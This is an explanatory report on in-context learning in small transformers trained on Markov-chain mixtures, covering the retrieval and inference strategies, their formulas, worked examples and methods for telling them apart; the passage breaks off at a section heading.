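# How transformers change their in-context learning strategy as the context grows

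## What changes when a model learns from a longer context?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, can pick up a task from its input alone. If a few solved examples come before a question, the model will often answer in the pattern of the examples. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) defines this ability, called in-context learning, as adaptation to a new task from a small number of examples in the prompt (the input text), with no update of the model's parameters. The amount of input affects how the model does this. It may use one method with three examples and another with three hundred. In small transformers, researchers can write such methods as formulas and check which formula matches the model's output at each input length.

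### How a transformer makes a prediction

A transformer works on tokens, the units into which software splits its input. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word, while in a small research model it may be one of ten arbitrary symbols. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training runs the model on many sequences and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its computation, to raise the probability of the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 if the model assigned the right token a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 if it assigned 0.9.

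Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers. Attention moves information between positions. At the position where a prediction is due, the model scores the earlier positions for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. The scores can depend on a token's position (always one step back, for instance) or its identity (earlier copies of the current token). A small feedforward network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention and the MLP both add their results to a running vector, the residual stream, and a final step uses it to compute the next-token probabilities. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) use a model with two rounds of attention and MLP, the simplest design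 known to produce all the strategies studied in the Markov-chain work.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, gives the highest probability to "Polish", though the prompt never states that the task is to name a nationality. Two examples are too few to teach the model which country goes with which name, so that knowledge must already have been in its weights, and the examples indicated which knowledge to use. If a prompt instead contained hundreds of examples of an invented rule, the model would have to learn the rule from them, because its weights would not already contain it.

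### Markov chains, beliefs and errors

Nobody can write down the ideal answer to an ordinary-language prompt, so much of the research uses Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probabilities for the next symbol, or state, depend only on the present one. For example, a chain might have two states, A and B. From A, it stays at A with probability 0.8 and moves to B with probability 0.2. From B, it moves to A with probability 0.6 and stays at B with probability 0.4. The transition matrix lists these probabilities with one row for each present state, (0.8, 0.2) for A and (0.6, 0.4) for B. Over a long run, this chain spends 75% of its time at A and 25% at B. These shares are its stationary distribution, which another step leaves unchanged, since 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75.

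Counting how often each symbol occurs in a long sequence (its unigram statistics) recovers the stationary distribution. Counting how often each symbol follows each other symbol (the bigram statistics) recovers the transition matrix, which contains more information. For example, a chain whose two rows are both (0.75, 0.25) has the same stationary distribution as the chain above, so unigram counts can't distinguish the two.

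A second chain has rows (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). Someone tosses a fair coin to choose between the two chains and shows an observer the sequence that the chosen chain produces. The prior is the observer's probability for each chain before any data, here one half. The posterior is the probability after the data. Bayes' rule computes it by multiplying each chain's prior by the probability that chain assigned to the data, then rescaling so that the results add up to one. Suppose the sequence starts at A (ignoring what the start itself reveals) and the next token is A again. The first chain gave this step a probability of 0.8 and the second gave it 0.4, so the posterior for the first chain is two thirds. It rises to 0.8 after a second such step and to about 0.97 after five. To predict the next token, the observer averages the two chains' predictions, weighted by the posterior. The probability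 of another A is 0.6 before any data, 0.67 after one step, 0.72 after two and 0.79 after five.

A transformer is using a retrieval strategy when its outputs follow this calculation and its weights store the chains it was trained on. "Strategy" here means only a formula from prompt to prediction that reproduces the model's outputs over some range of conditions. An inference strategy needs no stored chains, because it estimates the transition probabilities from the prompt alone, by counting. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats both strategies as Bayesian prediction with different priors. Retrieval starts from a discrete prior over only the tasks in the training mixture, while inference starts from a continuous prior over the whole source from which the experimenters drew those tasks. The paper calls the two predictors memorizing and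 generalizing, and Gibson and colleagues also use the terms memorization and generalization.

The two strategies give different predictions on a new task drawn from the same source. Suppose the prompt comes from a third chain with rows (0.1, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.4). The observer with two stored chains will settle on the second, which fits better, and keep predicting A after A with probability 0.4 when the true probability is 0.1. More context only makes the observer surer of the wrong chain. Counting transitions would eventually give an estimate near 0.1, but it needs a longer prompt. In the standard experiments, a chain has ten states and therefore a hundred transition probabilities, so a 400-token prompt supplies about four observed transitions for each. Gibson and colleagues note that recognizing a stored chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating one from scratch, but requires storing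 every chain's matrix in the weights.

KL divergence measures such errors. For two probability distributions p and q, it is the sum over all outcomes of p × ln(p/q), in units called nats, and it is zero only if the two agree. If p is the observer's mistaken prediction (0.4, 0.6) and q is the truth (0.1, 0.9), the divergence is 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln(2/3), or 0.31 nats. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) scores a whole transition matrix by averaging the divergences of its rows, weighted by the true chain's stationary distribution. The third chain spends 40% of its time at A, and the observer's row for B is correct, so the error for the whole matrix is 0.4 × 0.31, or 0.12 nats.

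Swapping p and q in the example changes the result from 0.31 to 0.23 nats. To measure error, Park and colleagues put the model's prediction first and the true chain second. To measure how well a reference formula fits, Gibson and colleagues put the formula first and the model second. Wurgaft and colleagues use a symmetrized version for their sequence task. Figures in nats from these papers are therefore not on the same scale.

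### Four quantities that papers vary

Context length, n, is the number of tokens or examples in the prompt when the model makes a prediction, and experimenters can vary it after training. Training sequence length, L, is the length of the sequences the model trains on. Park and colleagues train with L = 512 and run most of their tests at n = 400. A transformer makes a prediction at every position in a training sequence, so it learns from every context length up to nearly L.

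Task diversity, K, is the number of distinct tasks in the training mixture. Park and colleagues use Markov chains as the tasks and vary K from 4 to 2,048. They draw each row of each chain's transition matrix from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every possible row equally likely, and keep the K matrices fixed throughout training. Longer training therefore gives the model more practice on the same tasks without adding new ones. Their standard run takes 107,978 steps with 128 fresh sequences in each, nearly 14 million in all, and the model is unlikely to see the same sequence twice. When K is 4, all of these sequences still come from the same four chains.

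As the context length n grows, the model's weights stay fixed, so any change in its strategy is a change in how the same network responds to a longer prompt. Comparing snapshots of a model from early and late in training is a different experiment, even if the two plots look alike, because the weights differ between snapshots. For example, a model can acquire an inference strategy and lose it with further training, an effect known as transience, while the length of the test prompt stays the same.

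Much of the clearest evidence concerns K, L and the number of training steps. Park and colleagues' main map of model behavior plots training steps against K, using only 400-token prompts. Wurgaft and colleagues' maps use the same axes, with context fixed at 128 for their sequence task and 32 for linear regression. Gibson and colleagues also vary K and training time, but they average their divergences over all positions in the sequence, which mixes short contexts with long ones. They also predict that increasing L, the length of training sequences, delays the appearance of bigram inference during training. Such maps divide into phases, ranges of conditions in which one strategy best describes the model (the word doesn't imply a physical phase transition). But a map at a single context length can't show a crossover, the value of n at which one strategy replaces another as the best description.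 Finding a crossover requires varying n while holding everything else fixed, and experiments that do this are scarcer.

The papers use the same symbols for different quantities. For example, N is the number of chains, the sequence length or the number of training steps, depending on the paper. The second column shows how this report uses each symbol from here on.

| Quantity | Symbol here | Park and colleagues | Gibson and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues |
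|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context length at test time | n | l with the subscript "eval" | n | no separate symbol |
| Training sequence length | L | l | N | C |
| Task diversity | K | N | K | D |
| Training steps | none | none | t | N |
| Number of states | C | k | C | m |

In work on language models n usually counts solved examples, each of which may be many tokens long.

### Where the question came from

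*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie and colleagues with the first reading of in-context learning as Bayesian inference. Their starting point is that a document hangs together. A biography moves from name to nationality to occupation, and a model that predicts its next token well must work out from the opening lines what sort of document it is. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property the concept. A prompt of solved examples also shares one concept, and the model's answer is then an average over concepts, weighted by the posterior:

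p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

As examples accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the right concept. A prompt is unlike a natural document, since real biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows, provided that the evidence inside each example outweighs the error from these unnatural joins. The proof also assumes that the prompt's concept is among those in the training data.

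Xie and colleagues tested the idea on about 10 million tokens of synthetic text from five concepts, with prompts of 0 to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed on prompts from five random concepts outside the training family, as one would expect from a model that could only retrieve what it had learned. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, but could recover as more were added. Later work calls this pattern early ascent, because error first rises and then falls as context grows. Xie and colleagues suspected that the prompt's unfamiliar layout interfered with the model's predictions at first.

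The question also comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which replaced the correct labels in the prompt's examples with random ones and found that performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all the models tested. If the examples had been teaching the model which label goes with which input, performance should have fallen much further. The result suggested that language models were mostly doing task recognition, which means identifying a task they already knew, and relatively little task learning, which means learning a new mapping from the examples. For language models, the question about n is whether longer prompts shift the balance toward task learning.

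Park and colleagues then reported both effects in a single setting, two-layer transformers trained on a mixture of Markov chains. With 32 chains and enough training, error on a new chain first rose and then fell as the prompt grew, a pattern known as early ascent. When they shuffled the prompt, as a stand-in for wrong labels, error fell, leveled off and then rose slightly, a pattern known as bounded efficacy. They trace both curves to a mixture of four strategies (retrieval or inference, each from unigram or bigram counts) whose shares change as the prompt grows. The shuffling is a loose analogy, since it scrambles everything in the prompt, whereas Min and colleagues changed only the labels. The early-ascent result is stronger evidence. A prompt from a new Markov chain has the same layout as every training sequence, so the unfamiliar format that Xie and colleagues suspected can't explain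 the rise in error.

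## Which strategies can a transformer learn for a mixture of Markov chains?

The four strategies that Park and colleagues identified, retrieval or inference from unigram or bigram statistics, are each short enough to calculate by hand.

### The task

The K training chains have ten states each and stay the same throughout training. To make a training sequence, a program picks one of the K chains at random, draws the first state from that chain's stationary distribution and follows the chain for 512 tokens. Park and colleagues draw the selection probabilities at random, so some chains appear more often than others, although they report that the exact values had no interesting effect. Gibson and colleagues use the same task, typically with sequences of 256 tokens, and pick each chain with equal probability.

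Each state is a single token, and the vocabulary contains no other tokens, so the network can get information about which chain produced a string such as 8 3 3 5 0 3 only from the string itself. The network has two layers and uses a vector of 64 numbers for each token.

The tests use both seen and new chains. A prompt that ends in state 3 shows only what the model predicts after a 3, which is one row of the transition matrix. Park and colleagues therefore draw ten prompts from the test chain, one ending in each state, and stack the ten predictions into a full matrix to compare with the true one. They average the KL divergence over 30 repetitions.

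### The four formulas

Let the prompt be x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Let Tₖ(i, j) be the probability that stored chain k moves from state i to state j, πₖ(j) the long-run share of time that chain k spends in state j, and pₖ the probability that a training sequence comes from chain k.

Retrieval is the Bayesian averaging described earlier, with weights proportional to a score for each stored chain:

P(next = j) = Σₖ wₖ Tₖ(xₙ, j), where wₖ = scoreₖ / (sum of all scores)

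Unigram retrieval and bigram retrieval differ only in the score:

Unigram retrieval: scoreₖ = pₖ × πₖ(x₁) × πₖ(x₂) × … × πₖ(xₙ)

Bigram retrieval: scoreₖ = pₖ × Tₖ(x₁, x₂) × Tₖ(x₂, x₃) × … × Tₖ(xₙ₋₁, xₙ)

Gibson and colleagues also multiply the bigram score by πₖ(x₁), the probability of the opening token, but this factor matters little in a long prompt. Park and colleagues call this kind of retrieval fuzzy because the formula gives unlikely chains less weight but never discards them.

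The "unigram" in unigram retrieval refers only to how the formula weighs the chains. The formula then predicts from the chains' full transition rows, so the current token still affects the prediction. Park and colleagues also tested two variants that predict from the stationary distributions of the retrieved chains instead, and found that neither contributed significantly to explaining their models.

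For the inference formulas, write c(j) for the number of times state j occurs in the prompt, c(i, j) for the number of moves from i to j, and c(i) for the number of moves that start at i. With i as the last token of the prompt:

Unigram inference: P(next = j) = c(j) / n

Bigram inference: P(next = j) = (1 + c(i, j)) / (C + c(i))

Unigram inference gives the same prediction whatever the last token is. Bigram inference uses only the tokens that followed earlier copies of the last token. It adds 1 to each count and C to the total, so a transition that hasn't happened yet still gets a nonzero probability, and every state gets probability 1/C when the last token is appearing for the first time. Bayes' rule produces exactly these additions if every possible row of the transition matrix is equally likely beforehand, which is how the experimenters drew the rows. Unigram inference has no such exact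 result, because nobody has a formula for how the stationary distributions of random chains are distributed. Gibson and colleagues approximate the Bayesian prediction by adding 1 to the count and C to the total, while Park and colleagues use the plain frequency.

All four strategies are Bayesian predictions in a loose sense, but unigram retrieval wrongly assumes that tokens are independent draws. It multiplies their stationary probabilities to get the probability of a sequence, although each token in a Markov chain depends on the one before. Bigram retrieval uses the correct probability, so it is the best possible predictor for sequences from seen chains, as bigram inference is for sequences from new ones.

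Gibson and colleagues show that a fifth strategy, counting triples of tokens, would gain nothing over counting pairs in a long prompt. The next state of a Markov chain depends only on the present one, so also using the previous state doesn't change the best predictor. In a shorter prompt, counting triples would do worse, because the same number of tokens would be spread over a thousand counts instead of a hundred.

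### What other papers call them

| Name here | Park and colleagues | Gibson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | Uni-Ret | 1-Mem |
| Bigram retrieval | Bi-Ret | 2-Mem |
| Unigram inference | Uni-Inf | 1-Gen |
| Bigram inference | Bi-Inf | 2-Gen |

Gibson and colleagues also name the conditions, or phases, under which a network behaves like each formula. The two memorizing phases are M₁ and M₂, and the two generalizing phases are G₁ and G₂.

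Wurgaft and colleagues call the two strategies memorizing and generalizing. Their sequence task uses urns instead of Markov chains, and each token is an independent draw from one urn. The symbol counts therefore contain all the information the prompt has about the urn, so each strategy has only one version. Wurgaft and colleagues also match the two strategies to older labels from other tasks. In linear regression, retrieval is called dMMSE and inference is called ridge regression. In classification, the usual terms are in-weights learning and in-context learning, where "in-context learning" has a narrower meaning than it does here.

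*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) tests transformers on matrices outside the training set to distinguish estimating the transition probabilities from the context, which this report calls bigram inference, from memorizing the training matrices. Estimation appears only above a certain model size and amount of training data. Which strategies a network learns depends on its training, and the formulas are only candidates until someone compares them with the network's outputs.

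### A worked example

Suppose a model has trained on only two Markov chains, picked equally often, each with states A and B. The sticky chain stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and the switching chain stays with probability 0.1. Given the prompt AAAABBBBAA, the model must estimate the probability that the next token is A.

The prompt contains six A's and four B's. Its nine transitions are four from A to A, one from A to B, three from B to B and one from B to A, so it stays in the same state seven times and switches twice.

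Unigram retrieval can't distinguish the two chains because both spend half their time in each state. Each chain gets a score of 0.5 × 0.5¹⁰ and therefore a weight of one half, so the prediction is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

In bigram retrieval, each stay multiplies the odds of the sticky chain by 9 and each switch divides them by 9, so seven stays and two switches give odds of 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1. Bigram retrieval therefore puts almost all its weight on the sticky chain and predicts A with a probability just under 0.9.

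Unigram inference predicts A with probability 0.6, because six of the ten tokens are A. Bigram inference uses only the five moves that start at A (the final A has no successor yet). Four of these went to A, so it predicts A with probability (4 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 0.71.

If the sticky chain produced this prompt, the right answer is 0.9, which bigram retrieval already gives after ten tokens. Bigram inference would also approach 0.9 with more tokens, but five observed moves are too few. Unigram retrieval can't tell the two chains apart in this example because they have identical stationary distributions. Random ten-state chains rarely do, so with enough tokens unigram retrieval can also find the right chain.

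### The same model on a new chain

Suppose the prompt comes from a chain that was not in training and stays in its current state with probability 0.7. The table shows the probability that A follows A that each strategy approaches as the prompt grows, alongside the value for a chain seen in training. The last column gives the KL divergence on the new chain, with the prediction as the first argument, as Park and colleagues compute it.

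| Strategy | After AAAABBBBAA | Long prompt, sticky chain (true value 0.9) | Long prompt, new chain (true value 0.7) | Error on the new chain, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.087 |
| Bigram retrieval | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.116 |
| Unigram inference | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.087 |
| Bigram inference | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 |

Only bigram inference reaches the right answer on the new chain, and it does so slowly. With 100 tokens, about 50 moves start at A, and the estimate is typically off by about 0.06. With 400 tokens, the typical error falls to about 0.03.

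Bigram retrieval settles on the wrong chain, like the observer with two stored chains described earlier. In ten moves, the new chain stays about seven times and switches about three times, which multiplies the odds in favor of the sticky chain by 9⁴, or 6,561. After a few dozen tokens, bigram retrieval keeps predicting a stay with probability 0.9.

With a single token in the prompt, retrieval gives the two stored chains equal weights, so it predicts 0.5 and its error is 0.087 nats. A long prompt raises the error to 0.116 nats, because the average of the two chains was a better guess than the one that matches the prompt best. A longer prompt would reduce the error if the best match were closer. For a new chain that stays put with probability 0.8, the sticky chain gives an error of only 0.037 nats, against 0.22 for the average.

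### Why the nearest chain can be worse than the average

Ten-state chains behave more like the first of these cases. This is surprising, because a longer prompt lets a retrieval strategy find the closest stored chain more reliably, and one would expect that chain to outperform a blend of all of them. Park and colleagues attribute the result to how distances behave in many dimensions.

A two-state chain is described by two numbers, the probability of staying at A and the probability of staying at B, so each chain is a point in a square. If a transformer has memorized 32 training chains, a new chain will usually be within about 0.1 of one of them, and the transformer can predict well with that chain's probabilities. The transition matrix of a ten-state chain has ten rows with nine free probabilities each, so the chain is a point in a 90-dimensional space. Even a few thousand training chains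 leave that space almost empty. A memorized chain may resemble the new one in a row or two, but it is very unlikely to do so in all ten.

The average of the stored chains is a safer guess than the nearest stored chain. With ten states and many random chains, it gives each state a probability of nearly 0.1, which is never very wrong. If rows come from a uniform Dirichlet distribution over C states, predicting with another random row gives an expected divergence from the true row of 1 − 1/C, or 0.9 nats for ten states. Predicting 0.1 for every state gives 0.53 nats. The nearest stored chain does better than a random one, but it beats the average only if its expected divergence is below about 0.53 nats.

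Park and colleagues drew a new transition matrix and compared its divergence from the overall average with its divergence from the nearest matrix in a stored set. They repeated this for 30 random seeds at various numbers of states. As the number of states rose, the divergence from the nearest matrix grew much faster than the divergence from the average, and the nearest matrix became a worse guess than the average. Changing the size of the stored set had only a mild effect.

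This explains why a retrieval strategy's predictions get worse on a new chain as n grows. With almost no context, the weights are spread over all the stored chains, so the prediction is close to their average. With more tokens, the weights concentrate on fewer chains, and the prediction moves toward a single chain that is farther from the truth than the average is. On a seen chain, more tokens improve the prediction because the weights concentrate on the correct chain.

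Calling the retrieved chain "nearest" is a slight simplification. With a long prompt, bigram retrieval settles on the chain with the smallest divergence when the true chain comes first in the formula. Park and colleagues put the prediction first when they measure errors, which can rank the chains differently. Unigram retrieval settles on the chain whose stationary distribution fits best. The stationary distribution puts little constraint on the individual rows of the transition matrix, so on new chains unigram retrieval should end up no better than bigram retrieval, and probably worse.

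### Why recognizing a chain takes fewer tokens than estimating one

To recognize a chain, the model uses each token to help choose from a list of stored chains. Suppose there are 128 equally likely chains. For the true chain to be as probable as the other 127 combined, its log-likelihood must exceed that of a typical other chain by about ln 127, or 4.8 nats. Each transition in the prompt adds about 0.9 nats on average against a random other chain, which is the expected divergence between two random rows, so six transitions are enough on average. Reliable recognition takes longer because some prompts are misleading and some stored chains are similar to each other. The loss that Gibson and colleagues calculated for bigram retrieval with 128 chains levels off at around 100 tokens.

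Unigram retrieval takes around 1,000 tokens in the same calculation because the stationary distributions of random chains are all rather alike. Each entry is a weighted average over the ten rows of the transition matrix, which pulls it toward 0.1. By a rough estimate, one token provides less than a tenth of a nat of evidence, about a tenth of what a transition provides.

Estimating a chain from scratch means estimating 90 free probabilities, and a move from state 3 gives no information about the other nine rows of the transition matrix. By a standard approximation, the expected error after n tokens is the number of free probabilities divided by 2n. Here that is 45/n nats, or about 0.1 nats at 400 tokens and 0.005 at 10,000. Gibson and colleagues also find that bigram inference catches up with bigram retrieval only at around 10,000 tokens, far beyond the 512 tokens of a training sequence.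 These figures describe the formulas, and a trained network may not match them.

When a chain is on the list, the weight on the wrong chains falls exponentially with the number of moves, while the error of a count falls only in proportion to 1/n. A longer list hardly slows recognition, because doubling K adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the evidence needed to identify the true chain, which is less than one extra move supplies on average. Gibson and colleagues calculate that the loss of bigram retrieval changes little as K grows, but the loss of unigram retrieval rises steadily and eventually exceeds that of bigram inference.

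The storage needed for retrieval grows with the number of chains, K. Each ten-state chain takes 90 numbers, so retrieval from 2,048 chains takes 184,320, while bigram inference uses the same short counting procedure for any K.

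## How can one tell which strategy a model is using?

After the prompt AAAABBBBAA, the four formulas gave the next A probabilities of 0.50, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.71. A model that gives 0.90 matches bigram retrieval, but so would a model that ignores all but the last letter and always gives A that probability after an A. Researchers therefore compare models with the formulas over many prompts, using four tests that need only the model's outputs.

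### Shuffling the prompt

Shuffling a prompt keeps the number of times each symbol occurs but destroys the order. The unigram formulas weigh the evidence only by those counts, so shuffling barely affects them, while the bigram formulas lose the information they depend on. Park and colleagues turn this into a score called bigram utilization:

utilization = [KL(T̂ₛ ‖ T\*) − KL(T̂ ‖ T\*)] / KL(Π\* ‖ T\*)

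T\* is the true transition matrix, T̂ is the matrix of the model's predictions on intact prompts, and T̂ₛ is the same for shuffled prompts. Every row of Π\* is the true chain's stationary distribution, so the denominator is the error of a predictor that uses only the overall frequency of each state. The test prompts come from seen chains. Any average below 0 counts as 0, and any average above 1 counts as 1.

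On a long prompt from the sticky chain, which stays in its current state with probability 0.9, the denominator is 0.51 nats. Shuffling raises the error of bigram inference from almost nothing to about 0.51, which gives a score of 1. Both unigram formulas predict 0.5 with or without shuffling, so they score 0. A shuffled prompt contains about as many stays as switches, and a small chance surplus of either makes bigram retrieval put nearly all its weight on one stored chain. Half the time this is the switching chain, which gives an error of 1.76 nats. The raw score therefore averages about 1.7, which the cutoff reduces to 1.

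A low score on a short prompt doesn't show that the model ignores order. After 20 tokens from a ten-state chain, the last symbol has typically appeared only about twice before, so bigram inference has little order information to lose when the prompt is shuffled. By a rough estimate, its score rises from about a quarter at 20 tokens to nearly 1 at 400, which could look like a change of strategy even though the formula stays the same. A shuffled prompt also resembles the output of a chain whose rows are all identical, unlike any training chain, so part of the rise in error after shuffling may be a reaction to unfamiliar input.

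### Distance to the training chains

To detect retrieval, Park and colleagues draw a fresh set of K chains from the same source as the training chains. They then check which set contains the closer match to the model's predictions:

proximity = 1 − [smallest KL(T ‖ T̂) in the training set] / [smallest KL(T ‖ T̂) in the fresh set]

The two sets must be the same size because a larger set would contain a closer match by chance. A model that reproduces a training chain exactly scores 1. A model with no preference for the training chains scores near 0, because the two distances are similar on average. The cutoffs are the same as before.

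Suppose the two stored chains stay in the same state with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the two fresh chains with 0.6 and 0.3, and the prompt comes from a new chain with probability 0.7. Bigram retrieval predicts 0.9 and scores 1. Bigram inference predicts 0.7, which is closer to the fresh 0.6 (0.023 nats) than to the stored 0.9 (0.116 nats), so it scores 0. A different fresh set could have reversed that comparison, so the score is an average over many draws.

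Unigram retrieval also scores 0 in this example, where it predicts 0.5, although it relies entirely on stored chains. The test checks for a single matching chain, but a retrieval formula outputs a blend of chains until the prompt is long enough to identify one. With 128 chains, unigram retrieval needs around 1,000 tokens to identify the right one, so the test can understate retrieval at 400 tokens.

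The test works only if the test chain was not seen in training. Otherwise, an accurate inference strategy would also produce a matrix close to a training chain, namely the one that generated the prompt. In the paper's main text, the test chain belongs to neither set, but according to a line in the appendix, the average is taken over sequences from seen chains.

Together, the two scores separate the four strategies:

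| | Proximity near 1 | Proximity near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Utilization near 1** | Bigram retrieval | Bigram inference |
| **Utilization near 0** | Unigram retrieval | Unigram inference |

### Fitting a mixture of the four formulas

Many models fall between these corners. Park and colleagues handle them with linear interpolation of algorithms (LIA), which finds the weighted average of the four formulas that comes closest to the model's predictions:

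choose w₁, …, w₄ to minimize the average of [p_model − (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄)]²

The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so two formulas can't cancel each other out. Park and colleagues fit the weights on 300 independent samples from seen chains, using squared error because it gave results similar to KL divergence with fewer numerical problems.

The fit requires prompts on which the formulas disagree in different ways. For example, if a model gives the next A a probability of 0.80 after AAAABBBBAA, it could be using three quarters bigram retrieval and one quarter unigram retrieval, or roughly equal parts of bigram retrieval and bigram inference. Other prompts are needed to distinguish these mixtures.

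The fit is good, with a remaining error of around 0.001 in most settings, rising to about 0.005 at the boundaries between phases, where two strategies compete. Park and colleagues compare this error with 1, the sum of the entries in a probability vector. A stricter baseline is to predict 0.1 for every state, which gives a squared error of about 0.08 against a random row. If their figure sums over the ten states, the fit leaves about 1% of that error in most settings and 6% at the boundaries.

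With four formulas to choose from, some mixture might fit whatever the model did. To check this, Park and colleagues ran LIA with four arbitrary formulas instead:

- a fixed random transition matrix
- a fixed random distribution over the states
- a probability of 0.2 for each even state and 0 for each odd one
- a probability of 1 for state 0

Fitting LIA with only the four arbitrary formulas made the phases disappear, and each weight stayed largely constant throughout training. When all eight formulas were fitted together, the original four got the same weights as before and the arbitrary ones got almost none. This shows that LIA doesn't produce phases from just any set of formulas. But the test is easy to pass, because the arbitrary formulas use at most the last token of the prompt. A plausible formula that also adapts to the prompt would be a harder test.

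Park and colleagues also applied the mixture weights they had fitted on seen chains to new chains. The mixture predicted the rise and fall of the model's error during training. This is good evidence for the decomposition, because the fit used no data from new chains. But the predicted error was always slightly too high. Park and colleagues suggest that the network may have a circuit that triggers bigram retrieval more readily on sequences from seen chains. If so, the mixture weights depend on the kind of prompt as well as on the model.

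### Distance to ideal predictors

Gibson and colleagues fit nothing. They compute how far the network's predictions are from each of the four formulas and take the closest:

D = ½ × (average KL(formula ‖ model) on seen chains) + ½ × (average KL(formula ‖ model) on new chains)

Each KL divergence is an average over all the positions in a 256-token sequence. The new chains matter because retrieval and inference differ most on them in a long prompt. A small D is hard to get by accident because there are no weights to adjust. The drawback is that D shows only how far a network midway between two strategies is from each, not the proportions in which it mixes them.

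D can also miss a strategy that a network is using. In one variation, Gibson and colleagues trained networks on sparse chains, in which a few moves have most of the probability. The training loss indicated bigram retrieval, but D didn't. They think this is probably because the retrieval formula makes extreme predictions on new chains, and the network doesn't copy them.

They also compare the network's loss with each formula's loss and look for plateaus where the two coincide. This is weaker evidence, because different predictions can have the same loss. For example, the loss of unigram retrieval rises with K and crosses that of bigram inference. At the crossing point, a matching loss doesn't show which of the two the network is using.

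Wurgaft and colleagues need to separate only two predictors, memorizing (M) and generalizing (G), so they place the model on a scale between them:

relative distance = (r + 1) / 2, where r = [d(model, G) − d(model, M)] / d(G, M)

The distance d is a symmetrized KL divergence or a Euclidean distance, depending on the task. A model identical to the generalizing predictor scores 0, and one identical to the memorizing predictor scores 1. If the generalizing predictor gives 0.7, the memorizing predictor 0.9 and the model 0.75, the score is 0.22 with the symmetrized KL divergence.

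A score of 0.5 is ambiguous because the model could be blending the two predictors or doing something else that is equally far from both. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore report absolute distances too. With symmetrized KL, the score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A model that gives 0.6 in the example scores −0.41, because it lies beyond the generalizing predictor on the side away from the memorizing one.

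The scale assumes that M and G are the only serious candidates. Wurgaft and colleagues found that in their settings, other predictors, such as always guessing the average, fell behind very early in training. They note that their analysis doesn't yet cover the four-strategy Markov task.

### When the formulas agree

Comparing outputs cannot distinguish two formulas that make the same predictions. For example, with few stored chains and a long prompt, unigram and bigram retrieval both identify the right chain and then predict from the same matrix.

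When a prompt comes from a chain seen in training, bigram retrieval and bigram inference make similar predictions if the context is very short or very long. With many stored chains and only a few tokens, retrieval averages over much of the stored set, which is close to averaging over the whole source, as inference does. At around 10,000 tokens, the bigram counts are accurate enough that inference predicts about as well as retrieval. Seen chains can therefore distinguish the two strategies only at intermediate context lengths.

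On a new chain, the two strategies converge to different predictions (0.9 and 0.7 in the two-state example). Long prompts from new chains are therefore the most useful for telling the strategies apart, but LIA's weights come only from chains seen in training.

A large K causes a similar problem. Gibson and colleagues find that their networks can appear close to both unigram formulas at once, because at large K both formulas give the states nearly equal probabilities. Park and colleagues find that the variant of unigram retrieval that predicts from stationary distributions takes a small share of the weight at large K, where it overlaps with unigram inference. As tasks are added, the two predictors' outputs converge, which shrinks d(G, M), the denominator of Wurgaft and colleagues' relative distance. Small errors in the model's outputs can then change the score a lot.

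### When the outputs match but the computation differs

Even a perfect fit doesn't show how the network computes its answer. The usual circuit for bigram inference finds earlier copies of the current token and predicts from the tokens that followed them. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network that can't do this. It summarizes each neighboring pair of tokens in the prompt, averages the summaries, and decodes the next-state probabilities from that average. When it was trained on enough chains and the summary had at least 100 numbers (one for each possible transition), its loss still approached that of bigram inference.

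A network can also get LIA weights of 50% and 50% without running two procedures and averaging the results. Suppose it counts transitions, but starts as if it had already seen five transitions from A that matched the probabilities of a stored chain. After AAAABBBBAA, it would give the next A a probability of (4 + 5 × 0.9) / (5 + 5), or 0.85. This single calculation gives the same result as an even mix of the stored value, 0.9, and the observed frequency, 0.8. With more tokens, the observed frequency would count for more, so fits repeated at longer lengths would appear to show one strategy gradually replacing another.

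### One context length at a time

Each of these tests can reveal a change in strategy along the prompt only if researchers run it separately at each context length. Park and colleagues' LIA weights and phase maps describe the model at 400 tokens. Gibson and colleagues average over positions, which hides any change. After averaging, a network that used bigram retrieval for its first 64 tokens and bigram inference for the other 192 would be some distance from both formulas, and so would a network that blended the two in fixed proportions throughout.

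To find a crossover, one draws new prompts from both seen and new chains at each context length and fits a separate set of weights for that length. One also checks how much the formulas' predictions differ there, because the weights mean little where the predictions agree.

Park and colleagues plot error against context length for the model and all four formulas, at several combinations of K and training steps. In each phase, the model's error follows that of the dominant formula, especially for bigram inference. But these plots compare errors, and two different predictions can be equally wrong. If the true probability is 0.7, predictions of 0.5 and 0.86 both have an error (KL divergence) of about 0.08 nats.

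## How does a Markov-chain model's strategy change as the prompt gets longer?

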